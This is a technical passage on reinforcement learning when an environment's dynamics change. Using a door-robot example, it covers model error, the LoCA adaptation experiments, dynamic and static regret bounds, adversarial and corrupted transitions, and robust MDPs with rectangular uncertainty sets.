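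Search can increase the damage by finding a route that exists only in the model. A planner picks whichever option looks best, and an option can look best because the model overrates it. Suppose ten routes all take 12 steps, and the model's estimates of their lengths have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 steps. The route that looks shortest will then take, on average, about 3 steps longer than predicted. With a hundred routes, the average gap grows to about 5 steps. A closed corridor keeps its old length in the model, so if it used to be the shortest route, the planner will choose it every time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. By this measure, a plan becomes riskier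 the further it departs from past behaviour.

A wrong prediction does more damage when the step it leads to can't be undone. Suppose the robot's door opens normally but latches behind it, and builders have blocked the last two cells before the desk. The robot's prediction about those cells is no more wrong than its prediction about a locked door, but after finding a door locked it can still take the detour. Once the door latches behind it, the robot is trapped, and no later learning will free it. Lobel and Parr's worst case has the same structure, with a small chance at each step of entering a state that the agent cannot leave. The size of the loss also determines when the robot should check first. If being trapped means a loss of 94 and looking through the window a loss of 1, the robot should look whenever the chance of a blockage exceeds about 1%. Likewise, a program should confirm that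 a copy exists before it deletes the original.

A learning agent can also mistake an outside event for the result of its own action. For example, the robot might try the locked door 20 times with its right gripper, then switch to the left and succeed because the caretaker has just unlocked the door. It has then recorded 20 failures with the right gripper and one success with the left. Because the left gripper keeps working, the robot will keep using it and may never learn that the right one works just as well and is faster.

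A related confusion affects experience replay, in which an agent stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Prioritised replay favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value the outcome implies. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* points out that this error can come from a change in the agent's policy or in the environment. Once the agent has adapted to a new environment, transitions from the old one have the largest errors, so prioritised replay selects obsolete data. The paper's method, DEER, estimates how much of the change in value is due to the environment and prioritises old transitions only where that part is small. On a simulated running robot, prioritised replay and DEER performed about equally when the environment stayed the same. When friction and joint damping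 changed by twice the standard amount, prioritised replay averaged 5,204 points and DEER averaged 9,856.

Old data can outweigh new data even when an agent replays everything equally. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much weight the old data deserve. If $n_o$ old and $n_f$ fresh observations have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the change has shifted the true quantity by $M$, the best weight on the old average is

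$$\beta^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2+\sigma^2/n_o+\sigma^2/n_f}.$$

If a robot has 1,000 old tries at the door and 10 new ones, a plain average gives the old tries 99% of the weight. With a noise variance of 0.09, the old tries should get 78% of the weight if the hinge has lowered the success rate by 0.05, and 1% if the door is locked. Old data are therefore useful after a small change and harmful after a large one, but the robot doesn't know the size of the change, $M$.

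An agent's measure of uncertainty may give no warning of this. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error margin to each prediction. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, on the assumption that all the data describe the same system. After a change, a model fitted to the full history can therefore be far off and still have a narrow margin. The paper's bound on the resulting error in a policy's expected reward has a term for ordinary uncertainty, summed along the policy's path, and a term for drift, which is the same for every policy. The bound is therefore conservative, like the original lemma, because a change in a corridor that the robot never enters would still widen it.

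Finally, a change may go unnoticed because the policy never visits the place that changed, as with the shortcut in Sutton's second maze. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning with a wrong model is at most the error in valuing the chosen policy plus the error in valuing the best one. A missed shortcut contributes to the second error. A robot that has settled on the detour can measure the first error by walking the detour, but it would have to try the door to discover that somebody has unlocked it. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports a gridworld in which the learning program Dreamer never found a shortcut that had opened.

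Harm can stay hidden in the same way. If builders close the detour while the robot is using the door every day, the visit-weighted damage is zero until the door is locked and the robot needs the detour. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the detour, the robot's only alternative, closes for good. After 60 days without a visit, there is a 45% chance that it has closed. A designer who estimates the damage from each change separately will miss this, because the damage from closing the detour depends on how often the robot would use it once the door is locked.

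### The LoCA experiments

In principle, an agent with a model should recover from a local change faster than a model-free agent. It can correct one entry in the model and recompute the whole plan, whereas a model-free agent has to revisit every state whose value has changed. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of this ability, modelled on experiments that neuroscientists use with rodents and people. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation".

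The test environment has two exits at opposite ends. At first, exit T1 gives a reward of 4 and exit T2 gives 2, so from most places the agent should head for T1. Once the agent has learned this, the experimenters lower the reward at T1 to 1 and train the agent only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave except through the exit. There it receives the new reward many times but sees nothing else of the environment. They then start it midway between the exits. An agent that plans well with its model should go straight to T2, although it has not been near T2 since the change. The LoCA regret is the total further training during which the agent still fails, so a perfect planner scores zero.

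In a gridworld of 25 by 4 cells, the results were:

| Learner | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full replanning at every step | 0 |
| One-step model, updates only the value of the current state | 1.7 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 14.9 |
| Model that predicts two steps ahead | 24.9 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead | 34.8 |

The longer-range models score poorly because their predictions reflect the old policy. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in the meantime, so away from T1 these models still predict the results of walking towards T1.

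van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned neural model and had set records on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a cart up a hill. At its best setting MuZero had a regret of 2.2 thousand steps, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa(λ). Having a model helped, but not as much as it should have on such a simple task. PlaNet, another program with a learned model, could not solve the task at all, so it received no score.

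Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it behaves almost optimally from everywhere after training only near T1. In a gridworld with some random movement, a learner with a one-step model passed if it updated the values of randomly chosen states. It failed if it updated only the value of the state it was in, and a learner with a two-step model also failed. Both failing learners mostly wandered back and forth between the exits and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) continued to T1 and collected 1, so a half-corrected plan can be worse than an outdated one.

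Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets, which the programs saw only as images. Both failed. When the programs kept all their old data, DreamerV2 went on overestimating the reward at T1. The experimenters also tried emptying the memory at the moment of the change and refilling it with 50 random episodes, which amounts to telling the program that the world has changed. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned from data they no longer train on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

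Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, resolved this dilemma by changing which transitions the replay buffer discards. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest transitions when it is full. Theirs discards the oldest transition near the new one, so new data from T1 replace old data from T1 and leave the rest alone. To learn which states are near each other, the program first explores at random and trains a network to place two states close together if one action leads from one to the other. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Sutton's Dyna all adapted. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 transitions, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement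 Learning Agents*, reached a similar result by giving different parts of the state space separate models, so that correcting one leaves the others intact.

### From changed rewards to changed transitions

The LoCA failures concern programs from 2019 and 2020, and remedies soon followed. They are also weaker evidence about locked doors than they might seem. The original definition allows local changes in the transitions, but the experiments changed only the rewards. The old transitions all still held, so the agent only had to update the reward for one exit. It didn't have to find the change either, because the experimenters had placed the agent where the change was.

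Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that their buffer would need more work if transitions changed, because the distances between states would change too. For example, the cells on either side of the robot's door are neighbours as long as it opens. If the door is locked, they are many steps apart, but a network trained beforehand still places them close together. New data from failed attempts could then push still-correct data from the far side out of the buffer.

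In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained a simulated walker with DreamerV3, a successor of DreamerV2, then changed the transitions by doubling gravity or halving the strength of the walker's motors. An agent that kept all its old data stayed stuck at an average return of 256 after the gravity change and 173 after the motor change. One that kept only its latest 10,000 transitions reached 459 and 467. The result reversed under a milder increase in gravity, where the agent that kept everything recovered to about 900, its level before the change, and the one that discarded data levelled off at about 716. These results come from a single task with three runs, all from the same trained starting point.

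Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five runs per condition and added a test in which the old conditions came back. When the motors permanently lost half their strength, the average return was 177 with the full history and 323 with recent data only. When the strength alternated between full and half, the average was 481 with the full history and 290 with recent data. With no change at all, the averages were 936 and 735. For permanent losses, recent data became the better choice between a 40% and a 50% loss of strength. This agrees with the formula for $\beta^*$, and it means that an agent can lose much of its return by relying only on recent data when a change is small, temporary or absent.

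A weaker motor affects every step the walker takes, so the walker constantly gets new evidence of the change. A locked door affects only one transition, and an agent that avoids the door gets no evidence that it is locked. These results therefore measure the damage from outdated data more directly than LoCA did, but they don't test whether an agent can keep an accurate model of places it has stopped visiting.

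Even an accurate model might not be enough. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on a sequence of tasks and let it keep all its data. The world model retained essentially everything measurable about the earlier tasks, but the actor, the separate network that chooses actions, lost the ability to perform them. Further reinforcement learning inside the intact model did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs, while training the actor to imitate the best of the model's imagined episodes restored it in all three. The simulation lemma compares one fixed policy's performance in the model and in the world, so it can't be used to detect this kind of failure. After months of using the door, the door robot could still have a perfect model of the detour but a policy that can no longer follow it.

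## Choosing a goal that can be met: what can and cannot be guaranteed

Once a designer knows how much the robot can lose to a locked door, the next step is to set a limit on the robot's total losses that holds whatever the caretaker does. Whether such a limit can be guaranteed depends on what the robot's performance is compared with. No learner can match a robot that knows every morning which doors will be locked. But the door robot can match one that always takes the detour, starting on its first day, by taking the detour too.

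In learning theory, such a standard is called the comparator, and the shortfall against it is called regret. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of trips, so the average shortfall per trip shrinks towards zero. With linear regret, the robot may lose the same amount on every trip forever.

### Static and dynamic regret

Let $V_k^{\pi}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the transition function in force on trip $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the learner uses on that trip. Over $K$ trips,

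$$\text{static regret}=\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_k^{\pi}-V_k^{\pi_k}\big),\qquad \text{dynamic regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\max_\pi V_k^{\pi}-V_k^{\pi_k}\big).$$

Static and dynamic regret differ only in where the maximum over policies is taken. Static regret takes it once over the whole run, so the comparator is the single policy that would have done best overall. Dynamic regret takes it separately for each trip, so the comparator may use a different policy every time.

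Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and the caretaker locks the door for good after the 500th. The dynamic comparator uses the door for the first 500 trips and the detour for the rest, which takes about 9,056 steps. The best fixed policy is to use the detour every time, which takes 12,000 steps. Trying the door twice before turning round would take 13,115. A robot that always uses the detour therefore has no static regret, but its dynamic regret is 2,944 steps. Low static regret guarantees little in a changing world, because every fixed policy may perform poorly.

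### What a variation budget buys

Low dynamic regret is the more useful goal, but a learner can only achieve it if the environment changes slowly or seldom enough. The variation budget, the total amount of change over the run, sets that limit. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a version for episodes of $H$ steps, which compares each step with the same step of the previous episode, and add a similar budget for rewards. If $\Delta$ is the sum of both budgets and $T$ is the total number of steps, an algorithm by Mao and colleagues has a dynamic regret of at most about

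$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\,\Delta^{1/3}\,H\,T^{2/3},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\Delta=10$, the part that depends on time and change, $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, is about 21,500. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is a loss of about 2% per step.

The exponents come from balancing learning against forgetting. Suppose the agent discards its data every $W$ steps. It loses about $\sqrt W$ reward each time it relearns, or $T/\sqrt W$ over the run. Within a window, the error from old data is at most the amount of change since the window began, which adds a loss of about $W\Delta$ over the run. The two losses are equal when $W=(T/\Delta)^{2/3}$, and each is then $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In the example, the agent restarts every 2,154 steps, or 464 times.

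No learner can improve on this rate in general, as a thought experiment with two doors shows. Every 2,154 steps, the caretaker secretly chooses which door will open more often, by a margin of 0.0215. Telling the doors apart takes about $1/0.0215^2$, or roughly 2,154, tries, so the caretaker chooses again just as the robot is beginning to find out which door is better. The robot therefore loses a sizeable share of 0.0215 per step throughout the run, for a total loss on the order of 21,500. The caretaker's 464 changes use a budget of about 10. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on $\Delta$ and $T$, and Nonaka and colleagues call the algorithm's guarantee near-optimal.

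The remaining factors matter a great deal in practice. For a maze the size of Sutton's, with 54 cells and four moves, $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}$ is 6. With episodes of 20 steps, these factors together multiply the bound by 120. For a run of a million steps, the bound is then about 2.6 million, although such a run cannot lose more than a million. The guarantee becomes informative only after about 17 million steps.

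If $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $T$, the guarantee is useless however long the run, because substituting $\Delta=cT$ makes the bound on total loss proportional to $c^{1/3}T$, and the bound per step never falls. A caretaker who locks the door every evening and unlocks it every morning makes $\Delta$ grow this way. With 3.6 units of change and 1,000 steps a day, $c^{1/3}$ is 0.15, and the factor of 120 raises the bound far above the maximum possible loss. The bound covers every environment with the same budget, so the regularity of the daily pattern doesn't lower it.

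For rare but large changes, counting the changes gives a better guarantee than measuring their size. Locking the door once is a change of size $\Delta = 1.8$, so the regret bound $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 12,200 over a million steps. If a reliable signal told the agent when to restart, it would have to learn only twice, with regret of about $\sqrt{500{,}000}$ each time, or 1,414 in total. The signal, one of the oracles on the designer's list, could therefore lower the bound by about 10,800.

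### Transitions that change arbitrarily

When no budget limits how much the environment can change, theorists assume that an adversary chooses the transition function for every episode and may choose the worst one. Real environments seldom change this unfavorably, but a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for milder changes. No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret in this setting, so most results concern static regret.

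An adversary that controls only the rewards does limited harm. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives a bound with leading term $HS\sqrt{AK}$ over $K$ episodes, even if the agent has to learn the transitions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. Because the transitions stay fixed, a policy's expected number of visits to each state is the same in every episode, and only the value of those visits changes.

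*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) showed that arbitrary transitions are much worse. The proof uses a routing problem that one can picture as two parallel corridors joined by $n$ cross-passages. Each day, the adversary opens some of the passages, and the robot walks to the far end, crossing at any open passages it chooses. Finishing in one corridor gives a loss of 0, and finishing in the other gives a loss of 1.

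A fixed policy amounts to a list of passages to take whenever they are open. Whether the number of open passages on the list is even or odd determines the corridor where the robot finishes. The adversary can keep a secret list and, on most days, choose the corridor it leads to as the free one. To match the best fixed policy, the learner has to reconstruct the secret list from noisy examples. This problem is called learning parity with noise, and the best known algorithm for it takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time. Cryptographers build encryption schemes that rely on the problem being hard.

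The result holds even though the learner sees the whole map and all the losses after each episode, because the obstacle is computation. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, note that a learner could achieve a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$ by scoring every policy against this information. But even with two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{40}$ policies, or about a trillion.

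The proof also depends on the adversary controlling both the map and the costs. If each passage's cost comes from a fixed distribution, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues have an efficient method that does almost as well as even the best path of each day, as long as the robot sees the day's map before it sets out. A morning bulletin from the caretaker would therefore help the robot more than a full record in the evening.

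### The combination lock

A deployed robot usually sees only the states it passes through and the rewards it receives, not a full record of the day's transitions. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that under bandit feedback, arbitrary transitions make learning slow even with unlimited computing power.

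Their example works like a combination lock:

1. Each episode has $H$ moves. After each move, the robot is in one of two rooms, numbered 0 and 1, and one of them lies on the right path.
2. Before every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each move to decide which room is on the path.
3. From a room on the path, one of two actions leads to the next room on the path. The other leads off it, and the robot cannot return during that episode.
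4. The correct action follows a secret string of bits $x_1,\dots,x_H$ that never changes. In room 0 it is $x_h$, and in room 1 it is the opposite.
5. Only a robot that is still on the path at the end receives the high reward.

Because of the coin tosses, the room numbers are equally random on and off the path, so the robot can't use them to tell whether it has already made a mistake. Its only useful evidence is the final reward, which depends on all $H$ choices being right. It therefore can't learn the right choices one at a time, and its problem is as hard as choosing among $2^H$ slot-machine arms, or 1,048,576 arms for $H=20$.

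Tian and colleagues show that regret over $K$ episodes is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$. With 20 moves, regret stays linear until the robot has completed about a million episodes, which takes two years at one episode a minute. If the adversary tossed its coins only once and kept the result, the robot could map the building by trying every pair of room and action, of which there are fewer than 80, and then plan a route.

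The difficulty remains even when there are only a few possible transition functions. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) consider an opponent that draws one of $H$ fixed policies at random before each episode. The learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy it drew, and its regret can still be of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$. For the door robot, this would be a building with 20 hidden modes that changes mode every day. The hidden-mode model of Choi and colleagues is useful when a mode lasts long enough for the agent to recognise it and act on it, which a daily change may not allow.

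The exponential need for data disappears if the learner sees each episode's transition function afterwards. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK\log A}$, even if the learner sees only the losses it incurred itself. For a lock with 20 moves and a million episodes, this expression is about 210,000, compared with a maximum possible regret of 20 million. The learner still has to score the trillion policies, so computation remains a problem.

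### Promises that shrink as corruption grows

One way to regain a useful promise is to assume that the environment has a normal condition from which it departs only occasionally. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure the departures by

$$C^{P}=\min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h}\max_{s,a}\big\lVert P_{k,h}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

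The corruption $C^P$ is the sum, over every step $h$ of every episode, of the largest departure from the fixed transition function $P'$ that best fits the whole run. Ignoring other factors, the algorithm has a static regret of about $\sqrt K+C^P$, however the rewards change. It estimates transitions from past visits. After $m$ visits, it widens an estimate's error margin by an amount proportional to $C^P/m$, because all the corruption might have affected that one estimate. A further procedure gives the same guarantee without knowing $C^P$ in advance.

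Corruption and the variation budget rank the same events very differently. For 1,000 trips, counting the door once per trip, they are:

| What happens to the door | Variation budget used | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| The hinge stiffens evenly until the success rate has fallen from 0.90 to 0.14 | 1.5 | 380 |
| The caretaker locks it for good after trip 500 | 1.8 | 900 |
| A trolley blocks it on 10 scattered trips | 36 | 18 |
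| The caretaker locks it on every second trip | 1,798 | 900 |

A lasting change counts toward the variation budget only once, but it counts as corruption on every later trip. A trolley that comes and goes counts toward the variation budget twice, and as corruption only while it is there. A corruption bound therefore suits one-off interference. Ignoring constants, and with $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$, the corruption bound is about 50 for the trolley and about 930 for the permanent lock.

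Schlisselberg and colleagues object that one permanently unreliable point makes such a guarantee worthless. Their example is a vulnerable router in a communication network that otherwise behaves normally. If the router can do anything in every episode, $C^P$ grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and so does the bound on regret.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead limit how long a change can matter. They allow arbitrary transitions as long as, under any policy, the effect of the agent's starting position shrinks at each step to at most $e^{-1/\tau}$ of its previous size. The learner must also see the transition function and the losses after each step. Regret against a list of $N$ policies is then at most $(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log N}+\log N$. For a million steps and 1,000 policies, this is about 58,000 if $\tau=3$ and 536,000 if $\tau=10$. A locked door violates the assumption because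 a robot that keeps trying the door stays there, while one that starts at the desk stays at the desk, so the effect of the starting position never fades.

### A comparator that expects the worst

A designer can also let the adversary act freely within the rules of a game and lower the standard against which the agent is measured. In a Markov game, the next state depends on the agent's action and an opponent's action through a fixed transition function. The opponent can stand for a person, a fault or the weather. The lower standard is the minimax value, which is the highest average reward a policy can guarantee when the opponent plays as damagingly as the rules allow. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret against this value is of order $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, or about 10,000 over a million episodes, before other factors. The agent doesn't need to see the opponent's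 actions, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

A designer who adopts the minimax standard gives up any guarantee of exploiting the opponent's mistakes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest. Equilibrium play, which chooses each move a third of the time, fully meets the minimax standard but only breaks even on average.

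If the caretaker can lock the door at any time but cannot touch the detour, the robot can guarantee a trip of 12 steps. A robot that takes the detour every day meets that goal, even if the door is never locked and every trip could have taken half as long. If the caretaker can also close the detour, the robot can be stranded whatever it does, so any behaviour achieves the minimax value. A designer who sets a minimax goal therefore has to decide what the opponent can do, much as a robust planner needs an ambiguity set.

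### A few arbitrary steps

The door robot's world is mostly reliable, because the corridors stay fixed and the changes are concentrated at one door. Schlisselberg and colleagues model this by letting the transitions change arbitrarily at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode, while the transitions at the other steps follow an unknown but constant rule. The losses may change at any step.

Learning with fixed transitions usually relies on a policy's occupancy measure, which records how likely the policy is to be in each state and take each action at each step. The policy's expected loss is the sum of each of these probabilities times the corresponding loss. The method fails if the transitions at even one step are arbitrary, because a change at that step alters the probabilities of all later states and actions.

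The remedy is a conditioned occupancy measure, which separates what stays the same from what changes. Suppose the robot tries the door once and takes the detour if it doesn't open. If the door opens, the trip takes 6 steps, and if it stays shut, the trip takes 19. These two numbers are the same every day. Only the chance of the door opening varies, so the average trip takes $0.9\times6+0.1\times19=7.3$ steps on a normal day and 19 on a locked one. In general,

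$$q_h^k(s,a)=\sum_c \mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

Here $c$ describes the outcomes of the arbitrary steps, including the state and action in which each began. The factor $\varrho_k(c)$ is the probability that episode $k$'s transitions produce those outcomes. The factor $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ covers the policy's choices and the reliable steps, so it doesn't change between episodes. The learner can search over $\mu$ as if the world were stationary and estimate $\varrho_k$ from what it observes.

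The number of possible outcomes multiplies with every arbitrary step, so regret grows exponentially with the number of such steps, $\Lambda$, but not with the episode length, $H$. Regret against the best policy that uses only the current state and step is of order $H\sqrt{KS^3A^{\Lambda+1}}$, provided that the arbitrary steps are consecutive. With four actions, each additional arbitrary step quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same average regret. If all 20 steps of an episode were arbitrary, the factor $A^{H}$ would be about a trillion.

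The best policy, however, may need to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. In an ordinary MDP, the current state is enough, because the transition probabilities from it are always the same. Suppose instead that a fire alarm shuts two doors on some days. A robot that has found the first door shut should avoid the second, but its current position doesn't show whether the first was shut. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that with arbitrary transitions the best policy must depend on history. It also shows that sublinear regret against such policies is possible, but that regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ is unavoidable. For two states, two actions and 20 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about a trillion, compared with the million arms of the combination lock.

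When some transitions are arbitrary, competing with policies that use memory also takes more episodes. In a maze with 54 cells and four moves, the bounds of Schlisselberg and colleagues against history-dependent policies imply that each additional arbitrary step multiplies the required episodes by 216 if the arbitrary steps are consecutive and by 11,664 if they are scattered. Their algorithm for history-dependent policies runs in time polynomial in $S^\Lambda$ and $A^\Lambda$. The guarantee against memoryless policies requires fewer episodes, but the algorithm that achieves it isn't computationally efficient.

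These methods require the designer to specify which steps are arbitrary. If the designer doesn't know, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of arbitrary steps and gradually favour the copies that do well. With 20 steps, this takes 190 copies if two are arbitrary and 15,504 if five are. Regret then includes a term of order $K^{2/3}$, which Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect is higher than necessary.

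The main difficulty for the door robot is that the model fixes which *steps* of an episode are arbitrary, not which *places* are unreliable. If the robot can be at the door at any step, every step must be treated as arbitrary, because the lock could affect any of them. The designer can avoid this by letting the robot try the door only at its fourth step, so that $\Lambda=1$. The robot then cannot retry the door, and an average trip on a normal day takes 7.3 steps instead of 6.11.

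### Which changes to rule out

The designer has to choose an assumption that somebody can check. The caretaker may be able to confirm that the lock changes only a few times a year, which would justify a guarantee on dynamic regret. Nobody can predict when a trolley will block the door, but the designer could check a month of records to see whether this is rare enough for a corruption bound. If the door is entirely unpredictable and everything else is reliable, the designer can restrict when the robot tries the door. With no information about the door, the robot can still aim for the minimax value, as long as the detour stays open.

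Even a perfect regret guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot reaches the desk. The comparator moves through the same building, so if both routes are closed, it gets stuck too, and the robot's regret is zero even though it fails to arrive. A designer who needs the robot to arrive on time must state the goal as a deadline.

Suppose the deadline is 20 steps. The robot can try the door twice and still take the detour in time, since $3+2+15=20$. On a normal day, this policy takes 6.23 steps on average, 0.12 more than trying until the door opens. It meets the deadline whether the caretaker locks the door, the hinge stiffens or a trolley blocks the way. It needs no learning and no limit on how often the door changes. But it needs a working detour, so the designer has to rule out any event that closes both routes at once, for example by getting the builders to agree not to block the detour while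 the door is locked.

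## Building in tolerance before anything changes

The robot that tries the door twice and then turns round copes with a locked door because someone designed its policy by hand. For a building with hundreds of doors, or a walking robot whose every step depends on friction and load, a program has to find the tolerant policy. One way is to give a planner a set of transition functions and have it find the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Another is to train a learner in many simulated worlds.

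### Planning for the worst model in a set

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the first approach back to 1973. Its modern form dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out how to solve such problems step by step. The designer supplies an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ of transition functions, and the planner solves

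$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V_P^{\pi}(s_0).$$

One can picture a game in which the planner commits itself to a policy and an adversary then picks the most damaging member of the set. Suppose the set has a separate part $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ for every state and action, and the adversary may choose from each part without regard to the others. The best guaranteed value then satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation,

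$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The minimum is the only addition to the ordinary equation. Repeated updating still shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, so dynamic programming still works, but each update now requires solving an optimisation problem to find that minimum. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that this can make updates too slow for practical use.

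In the robot's door example, the inner problem is trivial because a failed try is always worse than a successful one. The adversary picks the lowest success rate $p$ in the set, so the door route takes $5+1/p$ steps on average, while the detour takes 12.

| Lowest $p$ in the set | Worst-case door route | Planner's choice | Average trip on a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.25 | Door | 6.11 |
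| 0.50 | 7.00 | Door | 6.11 |
| 0.15 | 11.67 | Door | 6.11 |
| 0.14 | 12.14 | Detour | 12 |
| 0 | Never arrives | Detour | 12 |

The planner's behaviour changes only once, when the set extends below 1/7. Until then, the extra computation produces the same policy as before, and the robot will keep trying the door forever if the caretaker locks it. Once the set includes values below 1/7, a locked door no longer traps the robot, but every ordinary trip takes 5.89 more steps, nearly doubling its length.

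Always taking the 12-step detour protects against a locked door but nearly doubles the length of a normal trip. A robot that remembers its failures and turns round after five of them needs about 6.11 steps on a normal day and 23 when the door is locked. The detour is shorter on average only if the door is locked on more than 35% of trips. The robust planner chooses the detour anyway, because it compares 12 steps with 23 and ignores how often the door is locked.

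The detour also protects the robot only against changes in the set. If the designer left the detour's transitions fixed, the planner sends every trip down a corridor that the builders may close and has no policy for the closure.

### Why the adversary gets a free hand in every state

The worst-case Bellman equation requires the adversary's choices in different states to be independent. This property is called rectangularity because the set of possible choices is then a product of separate ranges, one for each state, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

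Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this using the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a tour can visit every point of a network exactly once. Suppose only one state gives a reward, and the uncertainty set links the transitions so that the total probability flowing into each state is 1. The adversary chooses transitions that return the agent to the rewarding state as seldom as possible. It can do no better than a tour through all the other states first, so computing the worst case would also reveal whether such a tour exists. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that making the uncertainty set convex doesn't remove this difficulty.

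With rectangularity, the adversary's problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which the "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities. But rectangularity also lets the adversary combine choices that could never occur together. Suppose the robot can reach the desk through either of two doors, two steps apart, and the caretaker has only one padlock. An unlocked door always opens. The robot can walk to the first door, try it, walk on to the second if necessary and reach the desk in at most $3+1+2+1+2=9$ steps. A planner with a rectangular set has to allow for both doors being locked, which would take two padlocks, so it chooses the 12-step detour.

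The adversary's freedom depends on the type of rectangularity. Suppose the two doors are side by side, so that the robot can try either from the same spot. If the set is a product over states and actions, the adversary may again lock both doors. If it is a product over states only, the designer can specify that there is only one padlock. The best memoryless policy is then to choose a door by coin toss before each try. Each try succeeds half the time whichever door is locked, and the robot takes 7 steps on average. In general, the best policy against a set that is rectangular only by state may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP never requires it.

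If the padlock stays where it is, a robot with a memory can do even better. After one failure it knows which door is locked, so it needs only 6.5 steps on average. If the caretaker can move the padlock between tries, remembering the failure doesn't help, and 7 steps is the best guarantee. Grand-Clément analyses a small process with the same structure and proves that, in general, when the adversary may choose again at every step after seeing the state, some memoryless policy is optimal and any uncertainty set is equivalent to its rectangular extension.

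Rectangularity is useful in practice as well as mathematically convenient. A memoryless policy that is safe for every fixed member of a rectangular set is equally safe if the world jumps between members at every step. This guarantee requires no variation budget and no signal that a change has occurred. It is the best argument for using the method against unmodelled changes, though it depends on the awkward condition that those changes stay inside the set.

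In general, a cleverer equation cannot avoid the imaginary second padlock. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set's convex hull is rectangular by state. A designer who wants to use the fact that the building has only one padlock must either put that fact into the state, for example by recording which doors the robot has already found locked, or give up the step-by-step method.

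### Worst-case search under bounded drift

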